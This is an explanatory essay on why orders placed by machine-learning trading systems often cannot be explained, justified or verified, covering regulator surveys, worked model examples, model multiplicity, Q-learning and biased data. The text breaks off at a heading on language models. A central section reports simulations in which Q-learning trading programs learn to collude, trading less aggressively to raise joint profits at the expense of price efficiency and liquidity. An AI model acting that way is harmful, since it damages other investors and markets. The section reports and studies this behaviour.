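# Why a decision by an autonomous trading system may have no available explanation or justification

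## What it means to explain or justify one automated trade

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other financial instruments without a person approving each order. Early programs followed rules that traders wrote down. Many of today's programs use machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, and even the people who created the software can find it hard to state the reason for one of its orders. That reason matters to these creators, and also to operators, who run the system and answer for its orders; users, who supply the money it trades; and supervisors, the public bodies that police the markets and have to tell legitimate trading from abuse.

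An automated trading system buys 500 shares in a company at 10:31:07 one morning. One can ask what caused the purchase, whether it was reasonable, and whether anyone can check the answers. The word "explainability" often covers all three questions, but they require different evidence, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

An explanation is a true account of what caused the system to place this order and not another. It should cover why the system bought instead of waiting and why it bought 500 shares instead of 5,000, and the causes may be in different parts of the program. A justification shows that the order was reasonable given the information available when the system placed it, so later price changes are irrelevant. Verification is a check, before or after the trade, that the system decided as it should have. It requires a standard, such as a specification, a size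 limit or an approved version of the software.

A trade can have an explanation but no justification. Suppose a programmer puts a minus sign in the wrong place, so that a rule meant to buy after price rises buys after price falls. Anyone who reads the code can say exactly why the system bought 500 shares, but that explanation gives no reason to think the purchase was reasonable.

Now suppose the share is on offer at €20.00 on one exchange while a buyer on another bids €20.10, and the gap is wider than the cost of trading. An outsider can show from the public quotes alone that buying at €20.00 was reasonable, even if the system never compared the two exchanges and bought for some other reason that nobody can find. Justification in this sense shows that the order was reasonable but not whether the process behind it was any good, which is one reason a supervisor may not be satisfied with it.

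A firm can sometimes verify a trade that it cannot explain or justify. If engineers kept the model and that morning's data, they can rerun the model, get the same order, and confirm that the order came from the approved version and stayed within its limits. They still do not know which inputs mattered or whether buying was sensible. If the firm kept no data, a trader may correctly say that the system bought because the price had jumped, but no one will be able to confirm it.

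### From the order book to an order

An exchange keeps an order book for each instrument, listing the standing bids to buy and offers to sell at each price. Suppose the cheapest offers at 10:31:07 are 300 shares at €20.01 and 400 shares at €20.02. An order to buy 500 shares at once takes all 300 at €20.01 and 200 at €20.02, for an average price of €20.014. When bids far outweigh offers, traders call this an order book imbalance, and many read it as a hint that the price is about to rise.

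A program that sends such an order may only be carrying out somebody else's decision to buy. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), published by the AFM, the Dutch supervisor of conduct in financial markets, separates execution algorithms from trading algorithms. An execution algorithm carries out a decision that somebody made elsewhere. For example, a pension fund that wants a very large number of shares may use a program to buy them in small pieces, so as not to drive up the price. If our 500 shares were one of those pieces, the reason for buying this company would be a person's, and the program would have chosen only the timing and size of the piece. A trading algorithm makes the investment decision itself. High-frequency trading, which people often confuse with both, is a technique for processing signals and sending orders extremely fast.

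Machine-learning models work on numbers, so their creators first turn the state of the market into features, which are measured quantities such as the volume in the order book or the price trend over the last ten seconds. The next step depends on the training method.

In supervised learning, the creators supply many past examples, each pairing a set of features with the right answer, such as the share's price one second later. The program adjusts the weight of each feature until its outputs come close to the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the program has no right answers to copy, so it tries out actions, often in a simulated market, and comes to favour those that earned the most reward, such as profit. The AFM gives the example of a market maker, a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell, deciding at what price to place its next order. Its model has learned that in the present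 state of the order book, a bid at the fifth-best price level has contributed most to profitable runs, so the system places a bid there.

Language-model trading agents are a more recent kind of system. They use a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text. The model reads news, company reports and prices, then chooses trades, usually with written reasons. Those reasons are also text generated by the model, and checking whether they match what produced the order takes separate work.

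### One buy instruction, two ways of reaching it

Two examples from the AFM show where the reason for an order can be lost. In the first, experienced traders agree on what predicts a share's price one second ahead: its trend over the past ten seconds, the number of recent purchases minus recent sales, and the trend in related instruments. They choose a threshold for each and write a short function. If the price has risen by more than 1% over the past ten seconds, or one of the other conditions holds, the function returns "up"; otherwise it returns "down". Separate code sends a buy order whenever the function returns "up".

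In the other version, the firm replaces the traders' function with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The regression uses 1,000 features, including many kinds of relationships between them. Like the traders' function, it returns "up" or "down", and the instruction to buy does not change.

If the traders' rule produced the order at 10:31:07, the explanation is that the price had risen 1.2% since 10:30:57 and the rule is to buy after a rise of more than 1%. If the regression produced it, the explanation that the model returned "up" is just as short and true, but it leaves open why 1,000 numbers and their weights gave that result.

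For its own purposes, the AFM treats the firm's decision logic as unchanged and only the prediction logic as replaced, though it acknowledges in a footnote that one could argue the decision logic changed too. The AFM's view is a fair way to classify software. But for someone who wants to know why the system bought, it is more useful to say that the decision logic changed, since nearly everything of interest about the decision now happens inside the prediction.

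The traders' rule is not necessarily easier to justify than the regression. A 1% threshold that traders chose from experience may predict nothing, while the regression may have a long and genuine record of good forecasts. Verification is similar for both. Engineers can replay either one if they saved the data, but for the regression they also need the weights from the time of the trade, and the AFM found that firms update their weights regularly.

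The AFM calls the regression version "implicitly" machine-learning-based. A model supplies a value at one well-defined point, and code that a programmer wrote acts on it. In "explicit" use, the model chooses the action. The programmer gives a reinforcement-learning system a set of actions but does not know in advance which one it will pick in a given market state. A language-model agent that sends its own orders would also be an explicit use.

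This difference determines how much of an order people can explain by ordinary inspection. In the implicit case, anyone with the code can see why a forecast of "up" led to a purchase and, if a fixed line of code sets the size, why the purchase was for 500 shares. Only the forecast is obscure, but an operator can check a long run of forecasts against the prices that followed. In the explicit case, there may be no forecast. The model can produce direction, size and timing together, and the only purpose anyone wrote down is the reward, for instance "profit at the end of the session".

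### Who cannot follow the system, and why

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose path from one to the other they cannot follow. Whether a system is a black box depends on the observer, so the same program may be one to an investor but fully understandable to an engineer. Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis of opacity in machine learning distinguishes opacity that comes from secrecy, from a lack of technical expertise, and from the scale and workings of the models themselves.

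Secrecy mostly affects users, and operators who buy a model from an outside vendor. Trading firms have a practical reason for it. The AFM points out that a rival who can infer which features drive a firm's predictions might be able to steer that firm's trading by placing orders that push those features in the direction the rival wants. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to supervisors, who can ask firms for information. The AFM learned what it knows about these algorithms by surveying firms and then interviewing their specialists. Creators can see their own work, except for components they bought.

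Lack of expertise can affect supervisors and compliance staff as well as users. The AFM collected risks from the literature and from experts, including the risk that private firms invest so much in machine learning that supervisors can no longer challenge them properly. A similar knowledge gap may open inside a firm between the developers and the compliance staff. The AFM listed this as a concern and did not investigate whether it had happened.

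A model's scale makes its decisions hard to understand even for the people who created it. Publishing the code would address secrecy, and a few years of study would address a lack of expertise, but a person with full access and the right training would still face a thousand weights. For a logistic regression, that person can calculate how much each input contributed to the output. The resulting list of 1,000 small contributions is accurate, but a compliance officer cannot hold it in mind while judging whether the order was legitimate. Neural networks, which some of the Dutch firms also use, do not provide even this list as directly.

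Creators face a further problem that more access cannot fix. The AFM notes that a feature can be added to a model because it predicts the price, even if nobody understands why it does. Traders can be asked for the reasoning behind a rule they devised, but for many features in a large model, there may never have been any such reasoning.

### How common such systems are

In its 2022 inquiry, the AFM found that between 80% and 100% of the sampled firms' trading algorithms for equities and futures had a machine-learning component. Most used it implicitly. Almost all the models used supervised learning. They ranged from linear and logistic regression to neural networks, and tended to have hundreds if not thousands of features. For options, firms used machine learning less to produce the price signal and more to estimate quantities such as volatility. The AFM found no reinforcement learning, and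 fixed code acted on the predictions and could do little more than send, amend or cancel orders.

The models drew mainly on the state of the order book and the activity in it, and they used no analysis of the underlying business. So even from a perfect explanation of a trade, an investor would learn nothing about the company's earnings or prospects.

The AFM warns that these findings are a snapshot and do not represent even high-frequency trading in general. The sample consisted of proprietary firms, which trade their own money, so it hardly covers outside users with savings at stake. The firms traded at high frequency, over very short horizons, mainly as market makers or to exploit price differences between markets. The finding that they did not use reinforcement learning is probably the most outdated, since some firms told the AFM at the time that they might adopt it in the near future.

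*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives more recent figures. It covers 118 firms from across the financial sector, 50 of them UK banks. Among firms using AI or planning to within three years, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% a "complete understanding". The firms attributed the gap largely to their use of third-party models. They were rating their own understanding of the technologies, not of particular outputs. A firm can fully understand how logistic regression works and still be unable to say why it returned "up" at 10:31:07, so the 34% is best read as an upper limit on the share of firms that could explain a given decision.

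The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth and newest edition of its survey with the FCA, came out on 26 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, against 24% for third-party systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for third-party systems that firms rated highly material to their business. The gap between 77% and 24% may well reflect the size of the models as well as secrecy, if the systems that firms buy are more often large language models than the ones they build.

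The survey suggests that firms are cautious about autonomous trading. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions to people, while only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution as limited. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) notes that participation was voluntary. Legal 500 adds that most of the detailed findings are based on 105 full responses out of 196 and describe only the participating firms.

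The Dutch figure of 80% or more and the British figure of under 10% count different things. The British figure covers agents that act on their own authority, across a population that includes many banks and insurers. The Dutch figure covers any trading algorithm with a learned component, at firms that do little except trade. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. The AFM observed that a firm might answer "no" when asked whether it uses machine learning in its trading, and "yes" when asked whether its algorithms take a price or a volatility estimate from a machine-learning model.

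## How a learned model turns market data into an order

The purchase of 500 shares at 10:31:07 began with the state of an order book and ended with one message to an exchange. In between, a typical system computes features, combines them into a prediction, compares the prediction with a threshold, calculates an order size, nets the order against those from the firm's other models, and sends whatever remains to the market. Each step loses some information, though a person can still inspect what is left.

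### Three features and one purchase

A model with three features is small enough to work through by hand. I is the order book imbalance, meaning the shares bid for minus the shares on offer, divided by the total. A value of 0.5 means that traders are bidding for three times as many shares as are on offer. T is the price trend over the last ten seconds and V is volatility, a measure of how much the price has been jumping about, both on scales where 1 is a high value. The model computes

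score = −0.05 + 0.4 I + 0.3 T − 0.9 I V

and converts the score into a probability that the price will rise, using the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5. The system buys when the probability exceeds 0.52, which requires a score of just over 0.08.

Even the features omit information about the market. An imbalance of 0.5 can mean 3,000 shares bid for and 1,000 on offer, or 300 and 100. The bids may come from thirty traders or from one trader who plans to cancel. If the firm stored the order book, an engineer can check the 0.5 by recomputing it, but nobody can recover the orders from the 0.5 alone.

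The last term of the formula is an interaction, a product of two features, so the effect of each depends on the level of the other. With V fixed, each extra unit of imbalance changes the score by 0.4 − 0.9V. In a calm market with V = 0.1, that change is +0.31. It falls to zero at about V = 0.444, and above that point more imbalance counts against buying. The AFM interprets a large positive weight in a logistic regression to mean that the feature predicts well and that the price tends to rise as the feature grows. That interpretation works for a model without interactions. Here, imbalance has the largest positive weight, but increasing it in a volatile market lowers the score.

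| I | T | V | Score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.541 | buys |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.015 | 0.496 | does not buy |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.532 | buys |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.515 | does not buy |

Suppose the top row is the state of the market at 10:31:07, when the system bought. If I had been zero and everything else the same, the score would have been 0.01 and the system would not have bought. If only T had been zero, the score would have been 0.105 and the system would still have bought. Imbalance is therefore a fair explanation for this one order, as long as one adds that the market was calm, because with the same imbalance and trend, the system would not have bought if V had been above about 0.29.

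Imbalance does not explain the system's decisions in general, though. In the two bottom rows, where the market is volatile and the trend is strong, the system buys when there is no imbalance and does not buy when there is a lot. An operator who concluded from the first trade that the system buys on imbalance would mispredict both decisions. The interaction term, which lowered the score in the top row by 0.045, belongs to imbalance and volatility jointly. There is no natural way to split it between them, so any split depends on a convention, such as the one behind Shapley values.

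The threshold is easy to understand, because a person wrote it and can presumably explain why, for example to cover the cost of trading. But it reduces every probability to a yes or a no, so forecasts of 0.521 and 0.9 both result in "buy". With I = 0.5 and T = 0.2, the system buys at V = 0.28 but not at V = 0.30. Somebody who sees only the orders sees an abrupt change in behaviour, although the model's probability hardly moved.

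### From a probability to 500 shares

The model's output gives the firm a reason to buy but not a quantity. Suppose the firm's sizing rule multiplies 20,000 shares by the amount by which the probability exceeds 0.5, then rounds to the nearest hundred. A probability of 0.541 gives 820, which rounds to 800 shares. At the same moment, the output of another of the firm's models, which forecasts over several hours, is an order to sell 300 shares of the same stock. To avoid paying trading costs on both orders, the firm nets them and buys 500 shares.

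Neither model's output was an order for 500 shares, so a full explanation of why the firm bought 500 and not 800 has to include a second forecast, which covers a different period and may come from a different team. If the slower model's output had been to sell 1,000, the firm would have sold 200 shares while its short-term model was predicting a rise, and an outsider would naturally have assumed that the firm expected a fall. These sizing and netting rules are ordinary arithmetic, and anyone can follow them if the firm records each model's output. If it records only the orders it sent, that part of the explanation is lost.

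In the last step, execution, a program may take all 500 shares from the order book at once, or wait and place its own bid. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes trading firms as typically having a research team that produces signals and an execution team that turns them into orders. People who can explain the forecast may therefore be unable to explain the order, and vice versa. The execution program can also be learned, in which case fixed arithmetic no longer explains the quantity or the timing.

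### A thousand features

The three-feature model has one interaction. With 1,000 features there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A regression that gave a weight to every feature and every pair would have about half a million weights.

Real models probably include only some of these, but even a few are enough to rule out a simple answer. The AFM gives the example of an imbalance feature that enters a model in ten combinations with other features. In the small model, the effect of imbalance changed sign at V = 0.444. With ten combinations, the turning point depends on ten other quantities at once, so an engineer can't give a compliance officer a single number. The AFM worries that if somebody places misleading bids to steer the algorithm, the effect may go unnoticed for longer.

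Firms also feed in many versions of the same feature, such as the imbalance over the last microsecond, the last ten and the last twenty. These usually have almost the same value, so weights of 0.4 and 0 on two of them produce nearly the same predictions as 0.2 and 0.2, or as 0.9 and −0.5. A person reading the third pair would conclude that one version of imbalance is a strong reason to buy and the other a strong reason not to, when only the sum of the two weights has much effect on the prediction.

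A neural network passes the features through several layers of intermediate sums and applies a curved function to each sum. Interactions of any order can arise this way without anyone specifying them, and the network contains no list of them to read. No single weight stands for "imbalance in a volatile market" the way −0.9 does in the small formula.

### Why the creators do not know the reasons either

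The people who built the model know only part of why it contains what it does. They chose the features, the training period, the type of model and the measure of error, but nobody chose the value −0.9. A fitting program arrived at it because other values gave worse forecasts on the past data, and that is all the builders can say about it with certainty.

They can suggest a reason afterwards. Perhaps traders cancel more of their bids when the price is volatile, which makes imbalance misleading. This explanation may well be true, but the fitting program did not use it and would have produced −0.9 from the same data even if the explanation were false.

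The number also changes over time. The AFM observed that firms regularly update their weights, which can change how the algorithm behaves. Suppose a firm refits its model over the weekend, adding data from a turbulent week, and the interaction weight moves from −0.9 to −1.5. With I = 0.5, T = 0.2 and V = 0.2, the old model gives a probability of 0.530 and the system buys, while the new one gives 0.515 and it does not. Imbalance now turns against buying at V = 0.267 instead of 0.444. No programmer changed a rule, and the code that sends the order is the same. Some of what the operator had learned about the system's behaviour by Friday is wrong on Monday, and the only reason anyone can give is that the model was refitted with last week's data.

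*Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) follows one trading firm's efforts to explain the predictions on which its deep neural network system (one with many layers) traded. Tung, in *Comprehending machine learning explainability*, describes this research as a qualitative study of a high-frequency trading firm over time. Borch and Min found that explaining the system was a particular form of interaction between people and machine, with both anthropomorphic elements (treating the machine in human terms) and technomorphic ones (treating people in machine terms). They compare the relationship to companionship between species.

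A person who lives with a dog comes to know its habits without being able to inspect its reasons. Similar familiarity with a trading system can help an operator notice when it is behaving oddly. It is much weaker as an explanation in the sense used here, because an account in human terms can be vivid and still miss what caused the order. A study of one firm also cannot show how common such efforts are or how often they succeed.

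Wider fieldwork suggests that other firms have the same difficulty. Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes firms that no longer write strategies but build models that generate them. According to the University of Copenhagen's 2026 announcement of the book, he draws on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews, and finds that the systems are becoming opaque even to their designers. *The Absorption and Multiplication of Uncertainty in Machine-learning-driven Finance*, which also concerns practitioners, calls the result "critical model uncertainty". Firms adopt the models to reduce their uncertainty about markets, but become uncertain about how the models reach their predictions. *Model Talk* reports interviews with data scientists, developers, traders and portfolio managers, and concludes that complex models displace human judgment. If so, fewer people at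 a firm will have views of their own to weigh against the model's forecast.

### Equally good models that disagree

There is a further reason why "the data called for it" explains less than it seems to. Consider a second model in which volatility weakens the trend instead of the imbalance:

score = −0.05 + 0.4 I + 0.3 T − 0.9 T V

Suppose both models have been right on 53% of past occasions. With I = 0.5, T = 0.2 and V = 0.5, the original model gives 0.496 and does not buy, while the second gives 0.530 and buys. The firm runs only one of them, so whether it owns the shares at 10:31:08 depends on which one its fitting program happened to return. At V = 0.1 both models buy, but volatility affects their outputs differently, so the same decision has a different explanation in each model.

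Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 work, and cites recent research on volatility forecasters that have equal average error but respond differently to their inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that disagree about a particular case from models that agree for different reasons, the two situations in the example. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), the effect is prevalent where the quantity being predicted is noisy. That paper is about predicting reoffending, but the direction of a share price over the next second is surely noisy too.

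D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how arbitrary the choice between such models can be. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data (data not used in training). They retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records with changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The retrained models did equally well on the ordinary test but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

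D'Amour and colleagues found that identically built models can fail in different ways when used. Such failures are commonly attributed to differences between the world and the training data, but those differences alone should make identically built models fail in the same way. Part of the cause therefore lies in chance differences in training. None of their cases was a trading system, however.

The evidence from trading is mixed. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) tested models that rank shares and measured results by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. The seed controlled only which 60,000 of roughly 190,000 training examples a model received. Over blocks of 125 trading days, the best and worst seeds of one model design differed by as much as 4.39 in Sharpe ratio, while differences between designs reached only 0.60. Because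 the seed changed the training data, this is not quite underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it. A Sharpe ratio measured over 125 days also varies a lot by chance. Still, a firm that retrains on a slightly different sample changes the training data in much the same way.

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), by contrast, found that differences between seeds were negligible next to differences between types of model across several asset classes. The experiments used three seeds per model, though, and compared overall forecast accuracy. Two models with the same average error can still produce forecasts on opposite sides of a threshold at 10:31:07, so this result is reassuring about a model's general quality but provides little evidence about a given order.

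A firm could measure the problem for a single trade using self-consistency, a measure used in the recidivism study. It is how often models agree on one case when they are trained the same way on different samples of equal size. If 97 of 100 retrained models would have bought the 500 shares, the purchase reflects something stable in the data, but if only 55 would have, it depended a good deal on chance.

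A score of 55 does not necessarily make the purchase unjustified, because on a close call both buying and waiting may be reasonable. But the operator cannot say that the evidence required the purchase. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes up the phrase "crisis of justifiability", which Black, Raghavan and Barocas used in 2022 for cases like that of a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would accept. The applicant has a complaint because she is owed a decision on her merits, but no such decision is owed to a share.

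### Learning by trial and error

The models described so far all make forecasts. A reinforcement-learning program can instead estimate how much each action is worth in each state of the market and pick the action with the highest estimate.

Q-learning is a basic version. The program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, for instance each order size. After every action it changes one entry:

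new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just made + ρ × best value in the next state)

The number α sets how much a new experience changes an entry in the table, and ρ sets how much weight the program gives later profits relative to immediate ones. Suppose α = 0.01, ρ = 0.95, and the entry for a large purchase in the present state is 10. The program makes the purchase, earns 2, and reaches a state whose best action has a value of 12. The new experience gives a value of 2 + 0.95 × 12 = 13.4, so the entry rises by 1% of the difference, from 10 to 10.034. The program also picks some actions at random to try them out, less often as training goes on, and the only reason for such an order is the random draw.

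A person can read from such a table which action the system chose and by how much its value exceeded those of the alternatives. For example, the system bought 500 because buying 500 had a value of 10.034 and waiting had 9.98. But each value is a blend of thousands of past outcomes, in which an experience loses half its weight after 69 further updates of the same entry. The table does not record those outcomes, which also depended on what other traders were doing at the time and which actions were picked at random. The cause of the order is in that history, so someone could recover it only if they had kept the history and replayed it. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which makes even the comparison of values hard to trace, because an update after one experience shifts the values of many other states.

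### Trading programs that learned to hold back

The simulations by Dou and colleagues show that such a history can produce behavior far from anything a creator wrote. In each period of their simulated market, traders buy and sell a short-lived asset, comparable to an option about to expire. Two Q-learning programs each receive only the last price, the asset's last value and its current true value, and each program's reward is its own profit. The programs cannot communicate, and nothing in the code refers to a rival. Noise traders place random orders. A large group of other investors ignores news about the value, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after estimating from past data how orders relate to value.

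The researchers compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks from economic theory: full competition, scored as 0, and a perfect cartel, in which the traders act as one monopolist, scored as 1. A cartel trades less aggressively on its information, because large orders move the price and reveal it. Over 1,000 runs at each setting, the programs' average score was between 0 and 1 regardless of the amount of random trading. With little random trading, it was about 0.75, which meant profits about 10% above the competitive level. Prices also carried less information, and the market was less liquid. The programs had learned to trade less aggressively, which benefited them jointly, and the researchers call this collusion.

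They found two different causes for it. One arises when noise is low, because the last price then shows fairly well whether everyone traded with restraint. Early in training, while actions are mostly random, aggressive trading pays best. Once both programs trade aggressively most of the time, it pays less, and they learn that restraint pays after the last price moved only moderately. After a large move, aggressive trading remains the better choice, which punishes any program that abandoned restraint. Economists call this pattern a price-trigger strategy.

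To confirm this, the researchers disturbed the trained programs with surprise orders. An order of about 0.25% of a program's usual order size had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and more weakly in the one after. The researchers then retrained the programs without the last price as an input. The extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to restrain each other's trading.

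When noise is high, the price reveals too little for a price trigger to work, and the programs keep their orders small because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program gives the large purchase from the earlier example a value of 10 and a small one 9.9. A burst of random buying drives up the price, and the large purchase loses 30. Its value drops to about 9.71, so the program switches to the small purchase. Because the program then seldom tries the large one again, the low value stays, even though the loss was bad luck. The effect of a lucky gain on a large purchase does not last, because the program repeats the purchase and ordinary results bring the value back down. Noise affects large orders more, so over time the program abandons them. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".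 When they forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period in the noisy market, it made more money and the other did not react, but the first program still went back to its small orders afterwards.

An operator might ask why such a program bought 300 shares and not 500. In the quiet market, it held back because the last price suggested that its rival was holding back too. In the noisy market, it held back because large orders had, by chance, done badly during training. The update rule and the restrained trading are the same in both cases. The program's table is small by the standards of machine learning, with 46,500 entries (31 × 10 × 10 states and 15 order sizes), but the entries don't record which cause produced them. The researchers could tell the causes apart only because they controlled the whole market and could shock it, force deviations and retrain every trader in it.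 A real operator controls only one of the programs and can't do the same to its rivals.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because to him it implies a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues, who wrote the Wharton paper, deny any agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour, as earning profits above the competitive level when each trader could briefly gain at the others' expense by deviating. Whether collusion requires intent matters a great deal in law, but the same causes make the programs hold back, whatever the behaviour is called.

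Doubts about realism are more serious. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, in a market whose rules never change. At one period a second, that is between 231 days and nearly 1,600 years. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a workshop discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) asks whether anyone trains a trading program for that long, whether there are enough observations to do it, and what happens when market conditions vary. Dou and colleagues answer that live training is impractical because it takes so long, and that hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets first.

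Newer algorithms may also need much less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that programs setting prices for two competing sellers can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about 14 hours at one period a second. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut for one period. But the sellers faced fixed, predictable demand, a far easier setting than a securities market. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, points out that some earlier findings of collusion by Q-learning did not hold once noise was added. That objection applies to price-trigger strategies, which Dou and colleagues also found to break down in noisy markets, but it applies less to "artificial stupidity", which noise makes worse.

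The paper is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed when it came out in July 2025, although the *American Economic Review* had by then asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it. In its simulations, the two programs train together, each adapting to the other for millions of periods. Competing firms train their programs separately, in simulators that contain whatever rivals each firm has imagined. A price-trigger strategy learned through joint training might fail against an unfamiliar rival. The habit of avoiding large orders after early bad luck does not depend on who the rival is, so it seems more likely to carry over to a real market.

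## How faulty and biased data enter a trading decision

The program that set the weight of −0.9 in the small model fits weights to whatever data it is given, so a mistake in the data can change a weight just as a fact about the market can. Many of these mistakes are cases of look-ahead bias, in which a model is trained or tested with information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade.

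### Wrong times, wrong prices and missing quotes

If a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the exchange closes, a database that records only the date puts the announcement in the same row as that day's closing price. In a backtest, which simulates a strategy on past data, the system can buy at 16:00 on news from 16:05 and profit from the next morning's jump. A model trained on such rows learns that good news comes before the rise. In live trading, the system buys the next morning, at a price that already reflects the news.

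Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of headline timing with a simple trading rule. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and sells short (bets on a fall) after the opposite. When headlines were matched to prices by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When they were matched by publication time and trades were made at the next opening, it lost 6.7. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines appeared to earn an average of 103.0 basis points with date matching, but lost 8.3 with the correct timing.

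Share splits cause a different error when price data isn't adjusted for them. When a company splits its shares two for one, each holder has twice as many shares at half the price, and nobody has gained or lost. Unadjusted data shows a fall from €20 to €10. Suppose a system buys whenever the price is more than 20% below its average over the last 50 trading days. The average falls by only €0.20 a day, so the system gets a buy signal 37 days in a row. The damage can be worse in training, because if most one-day falls of 50% in the data are splits, with ordinary trading afterwards, the model learns that such falls are harmless, and the system may buy when a company really collapses.

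Companies also correct their accounts. Suppose a company reports a profit of €50 million in March and corrects it to €20 million in November, when its shares fall. If the database overwrites the March figure, the model learns that a low profit precedes a fall in the shares by eight months. In live trading, the system receives the uncorrected figure of €50 million in March and buys.

Missing quotes can reverse a decision within seconds. With I = 0.5, T = 0.2 and V = 0.5, the small model gives a probability of 0.496 and the system does not buy. If the price feed then freezes, the software fills the gap by repeating the last quote. A price that never changes has no trend and no volatility, so T and V drop to zero, the probability rises to 0.537, and the system buys even though the market is turbulent. Deleting incomplete rows before training is not necessarily safer. If feeds fail mostly when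 trading is heaviest, the deletions remove the turbulent periods most needed for training.

### Firms that disappeared from the data

Suppose that out of 100 firms, 90 return 8% in a year and 10 lose 60%. The average return is 0.9 × 8% − 0.1 × 60% = 1.2%. If the database drops the ten failures once their shares stop trading, survivorship bias raises the measured average to 8%.

The error is largest for the riskiest firms. Suppose 20 of the 100 had heavy debts at the start of the year and all ten failures were among them. The indebted firms lost 26% on average, but the ten still in the database returned 8%, the same as the healthy firms. A model trained on this database gives debt no weight, so the system buys distressed firms as readily as sound ones. If the surviving indebted firms had rebounded strongly, the model would have learned that heavy debt is a reason to buy.

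Wang's benchmark shows how large the bias can be. It uses 56 of the largest companies in the United States today. Equal holdings in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In 2022 they would have lost 12.4%, against the fund's 18.6%, and in 2026, up to November, they would have returned 11.4%, against 12.1%. The advantage disappears as the test period approaches the date of the list. Equal weighting may explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from choosing companies in 2026 for having done well since 2020.

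### Data from one kind of market

A sample can be accurate and complete and still cover too little. Suppose the creators of the small model had only data from calm months, when V stayed close to 0.1. There, each unit of imbalance adds about 0.31 to the score, so a simpler formula fits almost as well:

score = −0.05 + 0.31 I + 0.3 T

The data give the fitting program hardly any evidence that volatility matters. When the market becomes volatile, with I = 0.5, T = 0.6 and V = 0.6, the original model gives 0.515 and the system does not buy. The simpler model gives 0.571, which is enough for an order of 1,400 shares under the firm's sizing rule. A backtest on other calm months would not reveal the problem. Wang's benchmark includes a rally, a slow decline and the crash of 2020, when the S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. Many strategies have no such variety in their history.

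### When a learned relation lapses

Good data can also go out of date. The statistical relations a model has learned can change over time, which is called non-stationarity. Suppose the imbalance feature predicted price rises because most bids came from investors who wanted the shares. If traders then start placing and cancelling bids by the thousand, the feature takes the same range of values as before but no longer predicts much.

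The model's output does not show whether the relation still holds, because it depends only on the features and the weights. For the state of the market at 10:31:07, the model returns 0.541 even if the relation lapsed last week. That number reflects how often the price rose in similar cases in the training data, which may no longer be relevant. An operator can set an alarm for features outside their usual range, but it would not go off in this example because the features stay within that range.

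The change shows up in the results, but slowly. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 53% to 50%. Over n independent forecasts, the share that are correct has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 1,100 forecasts for the three-point drop to equal two standard deviations. A system that makes a forecast every second reaches that number in under 20 minutes, though it needs longer in practice because forecasts so close together are not independent. A system that makes one forecast per trading day needs more than four years. Refitting the model also helps only gradually, because a month after the change, eleven-twelfths of a one-year training sample still comes from before it.

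### Language models that remember what happened next

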